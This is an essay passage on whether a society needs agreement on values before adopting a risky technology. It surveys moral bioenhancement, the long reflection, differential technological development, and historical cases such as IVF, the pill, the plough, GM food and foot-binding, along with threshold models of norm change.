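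The second part of their case is about apathy. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes weapons built to destroy from dangers such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which grow because people won't change their behaviour. Restricting access does little good when nearly everyone contributes a small amount to the harm. But a government can tax carbon without perfect citizens, as long as enough voters will put up with the tax.

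Persson and Savulescu think traditional moral education is probably not enough, so they want research into drugs, genetic changes and other biological ways to make people more altruistic and just. There is little evidence that any of these would work. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that brain stimulation seems likely to affect only particular capacities, and not always in the desired direction. More empathy, for instance, may make people kinder to their own group and harsher in retaliating against outsiders. A society that waited for moral enhancement before adopting a dangerous technology would be waiting for something nobody has, and it would also have to decide whether the enhancement itself was safe to adopt.

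In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the Manchester philosopher John Harris reads his opponents as wanting to hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is infallible and compulsory for everyone. He objects that this would destroy freedom. He cites Milton, whose God made people "free to fall", and argues that people show no virtue in doing what they could not avoid. He also thinks moral improvement consists largely of better reasoning. According to the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, he regards cognitive enhancement as the best defence against disaster.

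The dispute sharpened over an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies its interference. They add that moral enhancement would not replace moral reasoning, because it needs such reasoning to be effective. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that stops people from choosing to try to be good could count as moral enhancement.

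A potential victim of a massacre has little reason to care whether the would-be killer became virtuous or merely harmless, though Harris may well be right about the word. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, makes the related point that critics still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong matters more than the good of people behaving morally. The freedom objection is more persuasive against compulsory treatment of whole populations, since most people would never have hurt anyone. But the arithmetic shows that Persson and Savulescu's proposal requires such treatment if many people have access to the means of destruction.

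### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a slower route that doesn't involve altering people's brains. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes the *long reflection* as a stable state in which humanity is safe from calamity and people debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. They would take large irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, only after this debate.

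In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made the long reflection the second of three stages. The first is *existential security*, in which humanity reduces the risk of its own extinction or permanent ruin to a low level and keeps it there. The last is to achieve whatever the reflection has shown to be worthwhile. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary in which suggested lengths for the reflection range from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

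In a comment on Wei Dai's July 2026 post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord described the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over the past three thousand years. He is wary of giving it a formal structure, which might trap people in a bad line of thought. He would include scientific work on what is physically possible and on the trade-offs of each route. Ideally he would allow thousands of years, and he thinks humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable share of what the future could hold.

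Ord says that people could still develop new technology during the long reflection. They would delay only choices that might put humanity's whole future at risk, until they could show that the risk was low or unavoidable, or find a safer version. He thinks that he and MacAskill both pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence.

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, thinks that more time to think would not be enough. In his view, humans are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are driven by status to a degree they seldom discuss. He thinks they need a long process of correction, which may fail. In the discussion, Ord wanted to deal with present emergencies before people settle down to think. Dai doubted that anyone could secure humanity against its own flaws until the correction was mostly finished, because people might drift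 into bad values or end the process early out of overconfidence.

People need safety in order to become wise, but they may need wisdom to make themselves safe. This is a serious difficulty for any plan that puts consensus first. Ord answers that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and he concedes that "first security, then reflection" is a simplification. With that concession, his plan starts to look incremental. People would make the world somewhat safer, think somewhat better, and use each improvement to help with the other.

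MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of *viatopia*, his word for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He contrasts viatopia with Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this won't be enough during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together and people will need a way to rank them. But his list of what a viatopia might contain includes material abundance, low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. People with very different ultimate values want these things, so they could agree on many of the priorities without the long reflection.

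### The order in which things arrive

A weaker version of the argument is that wisdom and safety should come earlier, relative to dangerous power, than they otherwise would. Sandberg recommends this policy for technology. Bostrom had named it *differential technological development* in a 2002 paper, as Nielsen (2024) recounts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought that governments probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still affect its timing. He wanted vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs to come sooner and biological weapons later.

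Brian Tomasik applied similar reasoning to knowledge and institutions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). The term *differential intellectual progress* came from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted AI safety research to outpace AI capabilities research. Tomasik extended the idea to social science, philosophy and institutions for international cooperation. He asks readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had raced to the verge of building general AI. They would have improved their beliefs and institutions along the way, but missed the centuries of further learning that the real world had.

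Neither version requires universal change. Suppose a dangerous technology becomes widely available in year *D* and adequate safeguards arrive in a later year, *S*. The period of danger lasts *S* − *D* years. A foundation that pays for better vaccines, which it can do without permission from people who disagree with it, may bring *S* forward by a year. The period of danger would then be a year shorter, whatever the rest of the world believes about God, justice or the good life.

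Pushing *D* back is harder, because competitors have to slow down too. Tomasik warns that if only the most thoughtful people slow down, they lose influence over the result. He would therefore like people in every country to recognise the need for reflection. This brings back some of the demand for broad change, but his proposals don't depend on achieving it. For example, he asks whether he should encourage a cousin to study physics and philosophy or electrical engineering, and thinks the argument slightly favours physics and philosophy.

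People also disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which critics feared would make the country behind it more willing to strike first, even though it sounds purely defensive. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom also thought superintelligence worth getting early because it could help with other dangers, but Nielsen suspects few people would now classify it as protective. These disputes are partly about values, but most are about consequences, so evidence can help settle them.

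### Who would do the improving?

People with defective morals would have to design the moral improvement. Persson and Savulescu admit this about enhancement, and it is also true of cultural change. In *Our Slapdash Cultural Change*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that a handful of writers and academics start most big shifts in norms, after perhaps a few hundred hours of thought each. They succeed because they are persuasive, which has little to do with whether they are right. By the time anyone can see the results, the new norm is entrenched and nobody can withdraw it.

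The usual reply is that flawed people have made moral progress anyway, for example by abolishing slavery in most of the world. Ord and Dai both base their hopes on this record, though Dai admits he finds the progress mysterious, which makes it hard to know how to keep it going. One commenter on Dai's post suggests that people with different blind spots correct one another. If so, reform is safest when many groups try different things and nobody can impose one answer, and a single worldwide programme of moral improvement would remove that protection.

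Hanson fears that the long reflection would turn into such a programme. In his 2021 post, he says that many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something close to a world government. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

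Ord calls the ban on all change a straw man, and his narrower list of delayed technologies answers that part of the objection, but it doesn't solve the problem of enforcement. Somebody would still have to stop every government and company from building a forbidden technology, perhaps for thousands of years, and whoever had that power could also decide which ideas were dangerous. Ord could reply that uncontrolled competition might also destroy the conditions for free debate. That risk is a good reason to look for limited agreements between governments, but it doesn't show that a guardian with global power would ever give it up.

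### What waiting costs

While a society deliberates about a technology, people die whom the technology could have saved. Suppose a technology would save 10 million lives a year but might cause a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people on Earth. During a ten-year delay, 100 million people would die who could have been saved, so the delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. A reduction that large is quite plausible for a very dangerous technology. But over a thousand-year delay, 10 billion people would die who could have been saved, which is more than the catastrophe would kill.

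A delay that long makes sense only if people also count the generations that extinction would prevent from being born. Bostrom counted them in 2003 and calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive will accept a ten-year delay but not a thousand-year one. So the long reflection, which is supposed to come before humanity settles its values, already depends on a disputed view about what we owe future generations.

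### Can people work out their values in advance?

Adams would doubt that people can get their values ready first, because he thought experience keeps changing those values. Tomasik wants more reflection, but he also grants that people's beliefs often follow their actions.

One commenter on Dai's post uses this to argue for taking small steps, seeing what happens and then discussing what to do next. People have moral experience only of situations they have lived through, the commenter says, so their intuitions about very unfamiliar ones are unreliable, much as a student may be sure she wants to be a doctor until her first month on the ward. Another commenter goes further, saying that people don't yet have values about unfamiliar situations but construct them when they encounter those situations, and could construct them in more than one way.

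Someone who thinks agreement on values must come first can accept this and still reject trial and error when a mistake could cause extinction. People don't need a complete moral theory to know that they want humanity to survive. For the worst risks, then, people may already share the necessary values and mostly lack knowledge and cooperation.

### Would reflection produce agreement?

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that even a long, safe and free debate probably wouldn't end in agreement, although MacAskill helped to promote the long reflection. They start from the claim that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, then ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and care enough to act on it.

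They don't find today's agreement encouraging. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but largely because these are useful for many other purposes. Once people have plenty of both, a person who wants the greatest possible pleasure and one who wants people to get what they desire will start to favor different outcomes. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the federal government, the Mormon church gave up polygamy after its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

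People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Two walkers who set out from the same place will still be close after ten metres, whatever their directions, but perhaps not after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them about ten times as far apart. The model illustrates the worry but doesn't prove it, because reflection would be less random if good arguments led people towards the same views.

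Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. People today naturally approve of the process that led to their values, and they might have approved of a different one if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Many groups also won their rights by protesting and going on strike, but the chickens that people slaughter, some 200 million a day, can't do either.

Their main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, as *moral realists* believe, the truth might seem so alien that people would decline to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, people start from different intuitions and follow different rules about which arguments to accept, so there is little reason to expect them to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best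 and what sorts of minds could have them.

The argument is convincing if only a narrow range of futures is good enough. Someone who would be content with any of a wide range of decent futures needs much less agreement, and a parliament deciding about embryo editing or a reactor doesn't need a theory of how best to use the galaxies. But the argument does weaken the hope that a society could wait for values to converge and then act with everyone's approval.

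Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about *moral trade*, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, he can start recycling in return for her not littering, and both will think the world has improved. Similarly, people with ordinary values might turn the Milky Way into their utopia while a small group of utilitarians took the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Only a minority, perhaps a very small one, would have to hold the correct moral view, as long as it had something to bargain with.

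Trade works badly when two groups each want as much as possible of the same resources for incompatible uses. Two religions that both value worship but have different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A majority could also ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority, or a few people could gain so much power that they had no need to bargain.

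Threats are worse. Suppose people use 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats by deliberately creating what others most hate. If good and bad count equally, the value of the future falls from 100 percent of its potential to 99 − 1, or 98 percent. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it falls to 99 − 100, or −1 percent. Bargainers would therefore need some rules before they began, above all a rule against such threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent these threats and still be stable and acceptable to all sides.

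## Do values change before a technology is adopted, or after?

Incrementalists expect people to reach much of their agreement on values by using a technology. Historians and social scientists have studied enough technologies to partly test this. Often a few committed people changed their minds before a technology spread, while many others changed theirs as it spread or afterwards, and some never did.

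*Techno-moral change* is change in moral beliefs and practices caused by a technology. The term doesn't imply that the new beliefs are better or worse than the old ones. The concept also goes further than Ogburn's cultural lag, because a technology can change the standards by which people judge it.

### Six ways a technology can change morals

Philosophers of technology distinguish six mechanisms in three domains: how people make decisions, how they relate to each other, and how they perceive the world.

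| Domain | What the technology changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The options people have | Ventilators can keep a body going after the brain has stopped working, so doctors had to ask whether they could take its organs. |
| Decisions | What an option costs | Reliable contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from about 85 percent to under 5 percent, and sex before marriage lost much of its stigma. |
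| Relationships | Whom people can relate to | Fast travel and cheap calls let people get to know distant strangers, and then they have to work out what they owe them. |
| Relationships | What people expect of each other | Email made a quick reply feel like a duty, and some countries now restrict messages from employers outside working hours. |
| Relationships | Who has power | American car buyers began comparing prices online, and salespeople became more honest with them. |
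| Perception | What people notice, and how they picture it | Ultrasound shows parents a fetus as a separate being and a possible patient. |

One technology can work through several of these mechanisms, and people with different starting beliefs may react to it in opposite ways. After seeing a scan, someone who already thinks a fetus deserves protection will probably feel more sure of it, while someone who doesn't may see a patient whose disease doctors could detect in time for an abortion.

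A technology can also change values that nobody expected it to affect. The economist Marina Adshade argues that contraception made sex outside marriage respectable, and that some unmarried couples had sex without contraception or found that it failed. More unmarried women then had children, and the stigma of that faded too. People trying to agree on the ethics of the pill in 1960 would probably not have considered single motherhood.

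### Duels, contraception and meat

The mechanisms explain how values could change after a technology is adopted, but the order is harder to establish in real cases. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) examines four large moral changes in which technology seems to have played a part.

In Britain, values about duelling changed after a new technology was adopted. Gentlemen had fought with swords, which took years of training, but during the eighteenth century they switched to pistols. Pistols were so inaccurate that fewer duellists died, and a tradesman could fire one about as well as an earl. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that once the middle classes took up duelling, it no longer marked anyone out as a gentleman, and by the middle of the nineteenth century it looked ridiculous. Hopster and colleagues add that the pistol helped the middle classes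 to join in.

The historian Robert Shoemaker, who supplied much of the evidence about pistols, rejects this explanation. In his London records, the great majority of duellists were still gentlemen in the late eighteenth century, although the share of other men had grown. He thinks ideas of honour had become gentler, and that men with a grievance could now go to court or publish a statement in a newspaper. He therefore places the change in values first, whereas Appiah places the change in who fought first.

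The contraceptive pill has a clearer history, in which some values came before the technology and others changed after it. Margaret Sanger had campaigned for birth control since before the First World War. In the 1950s, her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for the research that led to the pill because they already believed that women should control their own fertility. The wider public's views on sex changed later. The share of Americans who said that sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s, about a decade after the pill went on sale, to 55 percent by the 2010s.

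With meat, beliefs seem to have changed before behaviour. In a 2015 poll, nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people, and most of the others wanted at least some protection for them. Yet people in Europe and North America have eaten more and more meat since the 1960s. Hopster and colleagues think good substitutes, including meat grown from cells, could close this gap by making it easier for people to do what they already think is right. People may also never ask whether a practice is wrong if they believe they have no alternative to it. Hopster and colleagues cite the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists became persuasive once wage labour offered a plausible replacement for slavery.

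If people can't recognize a practice as wrong until they have an alternative to it, a society that waits for agreement before developing that alternative may wait a very long time.

### The period of uncertainty

In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel describe a period of *moral uncertainty* between old values and new ones, when people don't know which values apply to a new situation, or how. They think this uncertainty explains why some technologies cause bitter public argument while people get used to others without much fuss.

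Their clearest case is brain death. Hospitals began using mechanical ventilators widely in the early 1950s and soon had patients whose hearts beat but whose brains showed no activity. A neurologist who examined such patients in 1955 recalled that doctors had no language to describe them. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he told them defining death was a job for doctors. One American newspaper took his statement to mean doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another that they could stop. A committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for brain death in 1968, and most of the profession soon accepted them, though critics still complain the committee was too eager to help transplant surgeons.

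Doctors used ventilators for about fifteen years before they agreed on how to think about them. They could hardly have agreed earlier, because nobody had seen a patient of this kind before ventilators existed. But during those years doctors had to make decisions about dying people without knowing whether those decisions were right. The rule that surgeons may take a vital organ only from a dead donor stayed in place, though the meaning of "dead" changed.

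Different people also face the uncertainty at different times. Many women who used home pregnancy tests in the late 1970s were pleased with them, but some medical staff were alarmed, and one asked for laws to limit "such potentially dangerous kits". American students and university health services worried about whether unmarried women should have the pill. Many Black women had a different worry, because white officials had long tried to control their fertility. A national poll at any one time would combine the answers of people who had settled the question, people who were still confused, and people who had not yet faced it.

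### Polls on IVF

IVF is the most popular example of a technology that people first condemned and then embraced. A 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will, according to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults by telephone on 4–7 August. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* reports that 60 percent favoured the procedure, 28 percent opposed it, and 53 percent said they would use it if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one.

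These numbers are weak evidence of how attitudes changed between the two surveys. Harris ran one and Gallup the other, and they asked different questions, though *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, treats them as the same poll. The 1969 finding also covered artificial insemination and surrogacy. Gallup's question gave people a reason for each answer: they could oppose IVF because it was "not natural", or favour it because it would let childless couples have a baby. Americans also changed their minds about many matters of sex and family in the nine years between the polls. Without a poll from early 1978, nobody can separate the effect of Louise Brown's birth from the effect of those wider changes.

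The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against designer babies, disputes the usual story that the public first opposed IVF and later accepted it. Its *Happy Birthday Louise* says the first reaction to the 1978 birth was fascination and approval, and complains that people cite a public "turnaround" to suggest that everyone will come round to cloning too. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* likewise concludes that the loud opposition of 1978 didn't reflect what most Americans thought. The opposition came largely from institutions. *Robert Edwards*, a history of IVF's development, reports that Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and his colleague Patrick Steptoe in 1971, and that most scientists and doctors remained hostile for ten to fifteen years. Newspapers, by contrast, mostly treated the birth as a happy story about one couple, though *‘Now She’s Just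 an Ordinary Baby’* points out that they could easily have written a more critical one.

The timing is a problem for both views. In August 1978 the world had one IVF baby, and the first American one wasn't born until 1981. So most Americans approved of IVF before their country adopted it, but after they had seen it work. They needed a demonstration, and the people who provided it did so without public agreement.

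Approval of IVF rose in Australia as the technology was adopted. Doctors there achieved a series of IVF births around 1981, and *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001. Familiarity with IVF may have increased acceptance, but a general loosening of attitudes would produce the same trend.

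Accepting IVF has not led people to accept everything that clinics can do with it. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* found that the share of Australians who strongly disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex rose from 31 percent in 2007 to 40 percent in 2016. Approval rose from 6 to 9 percent, but that change could be due to chance. In a later Gallup poll of Americans, reported by the Illinois Baptist, 82 percent called IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 percent said the same of destroying the unused embryos it usually produces.

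### What the pill and the plough show about cause

A before-and-after poll can't show how values would have changed without the technology. To find out, researchers need to compare groups that got the technology at different times for reasons unrelated to their values.

*The Power of the Pill* (2002), by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, compares young women who had early access to the pill with women of the same age in other states who didn't. American regulators approved the pill in 1960, and married women soon started using it, but in many states an unmarried woman under 21 could not legally get it without a parent's consent. Around 1970, states began to lower the age of majority or let minors consent to their own treatment. The comparison was possible because states made these changes in different years, often in response to arguments over the Vietnam draft and the voting age rather than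 contraception.

Women with early access to the pill tended to marry later, and more of them entered professions that require long training. Almost half of the female college graduates born in 1950 married before age 23, compared with fewer than 30 percent of those born in 1957. Women made up 10 percent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 percent in 1980. Goldin and Katz credit the pill with part of these changes. A woman who could rely on it could start a long degree without giving up sex or risking a pregnancy. As more women put off marriage, those who waited also had a better choice of unmarried men.

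The result is in dispute. Many of the same states legalised abortion in the same years, and Caitlin Myers, in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), found that abortion explained the delay in marriage and motherhood much better than the pill did. She thinks the pill did contribute to the change in sexual behaviour. The studies measure what women did and don't show that anyone's moral beliefs changed, although it would be surprising if nobody's view of women's careers changed when millions of women became lawyers and doctors.

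The plough offers evidence about beliefs over a much longer period. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1970 that ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after children, so men took over the fields wherever people farmed with ploughs. Where people used hoes and digging sticks, women did much of the farming. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether this division of labour has influenced modern attitudes. They matched records of traditional farming for more than 1,200 ethnic groups to the groups' descendants today.

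In countries whose people traditionally used the plough, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was roughly 15 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar countries. Fewer women owned firms or sat in parliament, and people were more likely to agree that men should have first claim on scarce jobs. The pattern held when economists accounted for income, religion, family structure and inheritance rules. Hopster and colleagues call the effects robust but relatively small, since many other things shape what people think about women.

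Alesina and colleagues used climate and soil to test whether the plough shaped views about women, or whether societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt it. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and a society's views on women don't affect which of these crops its land can grow. Groups on land suited to wheat were more likely to use the plough, and plough use was still linked to modern attitudes when the economists counted only the differences in use that came from climate and soil. They also studied the children of immigrants, who had grown up in one country under the same laws but whose parents came from different farming traditions. Women whose parents came from plough cultures were less likely to work outside the home, which suggests that parents pass on the beliefs themselves.

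The method isn't perfect, because wheat-growing land may have affected women in other ways, for instance by supporting larger states and armies. But this is probably the best evidence that a technology can change values and that the change can outlast the technology by centuries, since hardly any of the people surveyed had ever walked behind a plough. It should also worry anyone who hopes that values will adjust for the better, because farmers took up the plough one field at a time, for good practical reasons, and their descendants ended up with a narrower view of what women should do.

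### Genetically modified food

Some technologies stay contested long after people start using them. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper for their size than ordinary purée, and at first they sold well. Then newspapers took up a dispute over whether GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats, sales fell, and by 1999 the chains had withdrawn the purée.

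The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops from 1998 to 2004. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61 percent of Europeans disagreed that governments should encourage GM food and 23 percent agreed. In 2015 the EU gave member states a new right to ban growing GM crops, and more than half of them used it on some or all of their territory. Meanwhile, European farmers were feeding their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it GM.

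Many Americans remained wary of GM food even though, unlike Europeans, they had widely adopted it and had time to get used to it. By 2018, GM varieties covered more than 90 percent of the land that American farmers planted with maize and soya, and people had been eating the products for two decades. That year, 49 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that GM foods were worse for health than other foods, up from 39 percent two years earlier.

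One likely reason IVF won people over and GM food didn't is that anyone could see what IVF was for. The gains from GM crops went mostly to farmers and seed companies, while shoppers got food that looked and tasted the same as ordinary food, which they could still buy at about the same price. Europeans had also just learned that beef from cattle with mad cow disease could kill people, after officials had assured them that it was safe. Using a technology seems to bring agreement when the users themselves benefit and trust the people in charge, so an incrementalist can't assume that it always will.

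### How many people have to change?

If values spread from a few people to many, a society may not need to persuade everyone separately. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how such a process can start or stall. In his model, a person's threshold is the share of others who must change before that person does.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and those two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

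Suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same. The first rioter would break a window, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to riot. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would shrink from 100 people to one. A journalist who saw both crowds would probably call the first a mob and the second a group of peaceful citizens with one troublemaker.

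The same holds for technology. Universal use of a technology in one country doesn't show that its people are keener on it than their neighbours are, and a country that refuses it might adopt it if just one person were less hesitant. A small push can also have a large effect. If something lowers everyone's threshold in the second crowd by one, two people become willing to follow the first rioter, and eventually all 100 join.

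A simple model shows how thresholds might arise. Suppose a new custom is worth *b* more to each person than the old one, but anyone who meets a person with the other custom loses *c*, perhaps through embarrassment or lost business. When a share *x* of people have switched, the new custom gives *b* − *c*(1 − *x*) on average and the old one gives −*cx*. A person gains by switching when *x* is greater than ½ − *b*/(2*c*).

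If the customs are equally good, so that the benefit *b* of switching is zero, a person should wait until half the others have switched. If the loss from a mismatch is twice the benefit, a quarter is enough. If the loss is no greater than the benefit, nobody needs to wait. A technology can lower the threshold by making the new custom more attractive, as a tasty meat substitute would, or by reducing the loss from differing from the neighbours. The model doesn't require anyone's ultimate values to change.

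### Tipping points in the laboratory

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested how small a minority can be and still change a convention. They put people into ten online groups of about 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in pairs, looked at a photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned a little money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. They saw only their own partner's answer, but each group soon settled on one name.

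The researchers had also placed their own confederates in the groups, making up between about 15 and 35 percent of each. Once a group had its convention, the confederates began to use a different name and kept to it. The new name replaced the convention in groups where confederates made up at least 25 percent, but not in groups where they made up less. Where it took over, between 72 and 100 percent of the group ended up using it. In one case, a single extra confederate seems to have changed the outcome.

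The algebra suggested that when two customs are equally good, as two names for a face are, people should switch only once half the others have. The actual threshold was lower because people judged by their last few partners. In a group with 25 percent confederates, someone will occasionally meet several of them in a row, conclude that the convention has changed, and switch. That person then helps to mislead others, while the confederates never switch back. If people had longer memories, the minority would have to be larger. So the 25 percent figure describes this game and shouldn't be treated as a general rule about societies.

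*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, describes an experiment in which members of a group repeatedly chose between two options and paid a penalty when their choice differed from other people's. At first, one option was better for most of them. The researchers then gradually changed the payoffs until the other option was better, which left the group with a harmful norm. They planted no confederates to start the change, so a member of the group had to switch first and pay the penalty.

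In 96 percent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the harmful norm. Many groups kept the norm even though their members would have gained by abandoning it together. In one version of the experiment, participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, and they set it so high that they trapped themselves. Groups did better when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain from change. The people who abandoned the norm first tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks.

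These experiments are good evidence about conventions, where people mainly want to do what others do, but moral convictions are different. Participants in Centola's groups had no moral objection to any of the names proposed for a face, and they lost a few cents at most by giving in. Someone who thinks that destroying an embryo is killing has no reason to stop thinking so because a quarter of the neighbours disagree. In an experiment reported in *Opposing Torture* (Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka, 2012), people who opposed torture out of strong moral conviction were less likely than others to give way to a majority who supported it.

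In Granovetter's terms, such people have thresholds that no crowd can reach. If 30 of the 100 people in the square would never riot, at most 70 will. Real societies may also contain a committed minority on each side, whereas Centola's confederates had no organised opponents. A tipping point can therefore change what most people do while a large group still thinks the new behaviour is wrong.

### The end of foot-binding

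Foot-binding in China was both a convention and a moral matter. For centuries mothers broke and wrapped their young daughters' feet to keep them small, which caused great pain and left many women barely able to walk. Reformers and emperors had condemned it without much effect, but it then ended within about a generation. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, 99 percent of girls born before 1890 had bound feet, and a survey found none among those born after 1919.

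In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why footbinding lasted so long and then ended suddenly. Families bound their daughters' feet because they believed that no respectable man would marry a woman with natural feet. A family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's chances of marriage, even if it hated the practice and knew that all its neighbours did too. The families' situation resembles the race game with two stable outcomes.

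In the late nineteenth century, reformers in China explained the harm that footbinding did and told people that women elsewhere had natural feet and married perfectly well. They also founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second pledge made the first one safe, because members' daughters could marry other members' sons. A society needed only enough families for their children to marry each other, and as it grew, it became easier for the next family to join. On Mackie's account, parents wanted much the same thing before and after the change, which was a good marriage for their daughters.

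Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They interviewed elderly women in many villages and found that girls with bound feet had often spent their childhoods spinning thread and weaving. They argue that binding kept girls sitting at this work, and that mothers stopped binding when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of the girls' work. If so, cotton mills did more than pledges to end foot-binding, and moral condemnation was most effective once binding no longer paid. Both accounts can be partly right, since a family that gains less from binding needs fewer other families to join it before it stops.

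### Does acceptance show that adoption was right?

One objection to all this evidence is that people may come to accept a technology because they have given up resisting it, or because they have adjusted their wishes to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called the latter *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An incrementalist can't cite either kind of acceptance as proof that the technology was good for people.

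Experimental evidence suggests that attitudes can change after adoption. For *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin surveyed San Franciscans about a ban on the sale of plastic water bottles. Their attitudes became more favourable as soon as the ban took effect, before they could have learned much from living with it. She argues that people come to accept something once it is part of their current reality. In a harsher example, mothers who had suffered foot-binding did it to their daughters, and many were proud of the result. Widespread use doesn't prove that people are content, however, since students who used TikTok daily would have paid for it to disappear.

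The objection is strongest when people have no alternative, because they then have the most reason to tell themselves that they like what they have. So, as a rough test, acceptance means more when people can still refuse the technology without losing much, and when they know what they would have instead. IVF does fairly well on this test, because nobody has to use it and most people who approve of it never will. If a worker says she doesn't mind answering email at night, her acceptance means less, because she may lose her job if she refuses.

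But the objection also applies to the values people held beforehand. The Americans who thought in 1969 that IVF was against God's will had grown up in a world where infertile couples had to adopt or accept childlessness, and they may have come to see doing so as a virtue. The plough, an old technology, partly shaped attitudes to working women in the cultures that used it. If adaptation makes later approval suspect, it makes earlier disapproval suspect too, so a society can't avoid the problem by insisting on the values it had first.

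Judging whether adoption was right therefore also requires evidence about whether the children are healthy, who has been made worse off, and what reasons people give for changing their minds. Some of those affected can never be asked for their views. The Catholic bishops, for example, object to IVF partly because clinics discard embryos, and parents' gratitude doesn't answer that objection.

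## When can a society learn safely by small steps?

Incrementalists want to collect evidence about a technology's effects by adopting it a little at a time. This is safe only if a society can still change course after its early mistakes.

### Piecemeal engineering and muddling through

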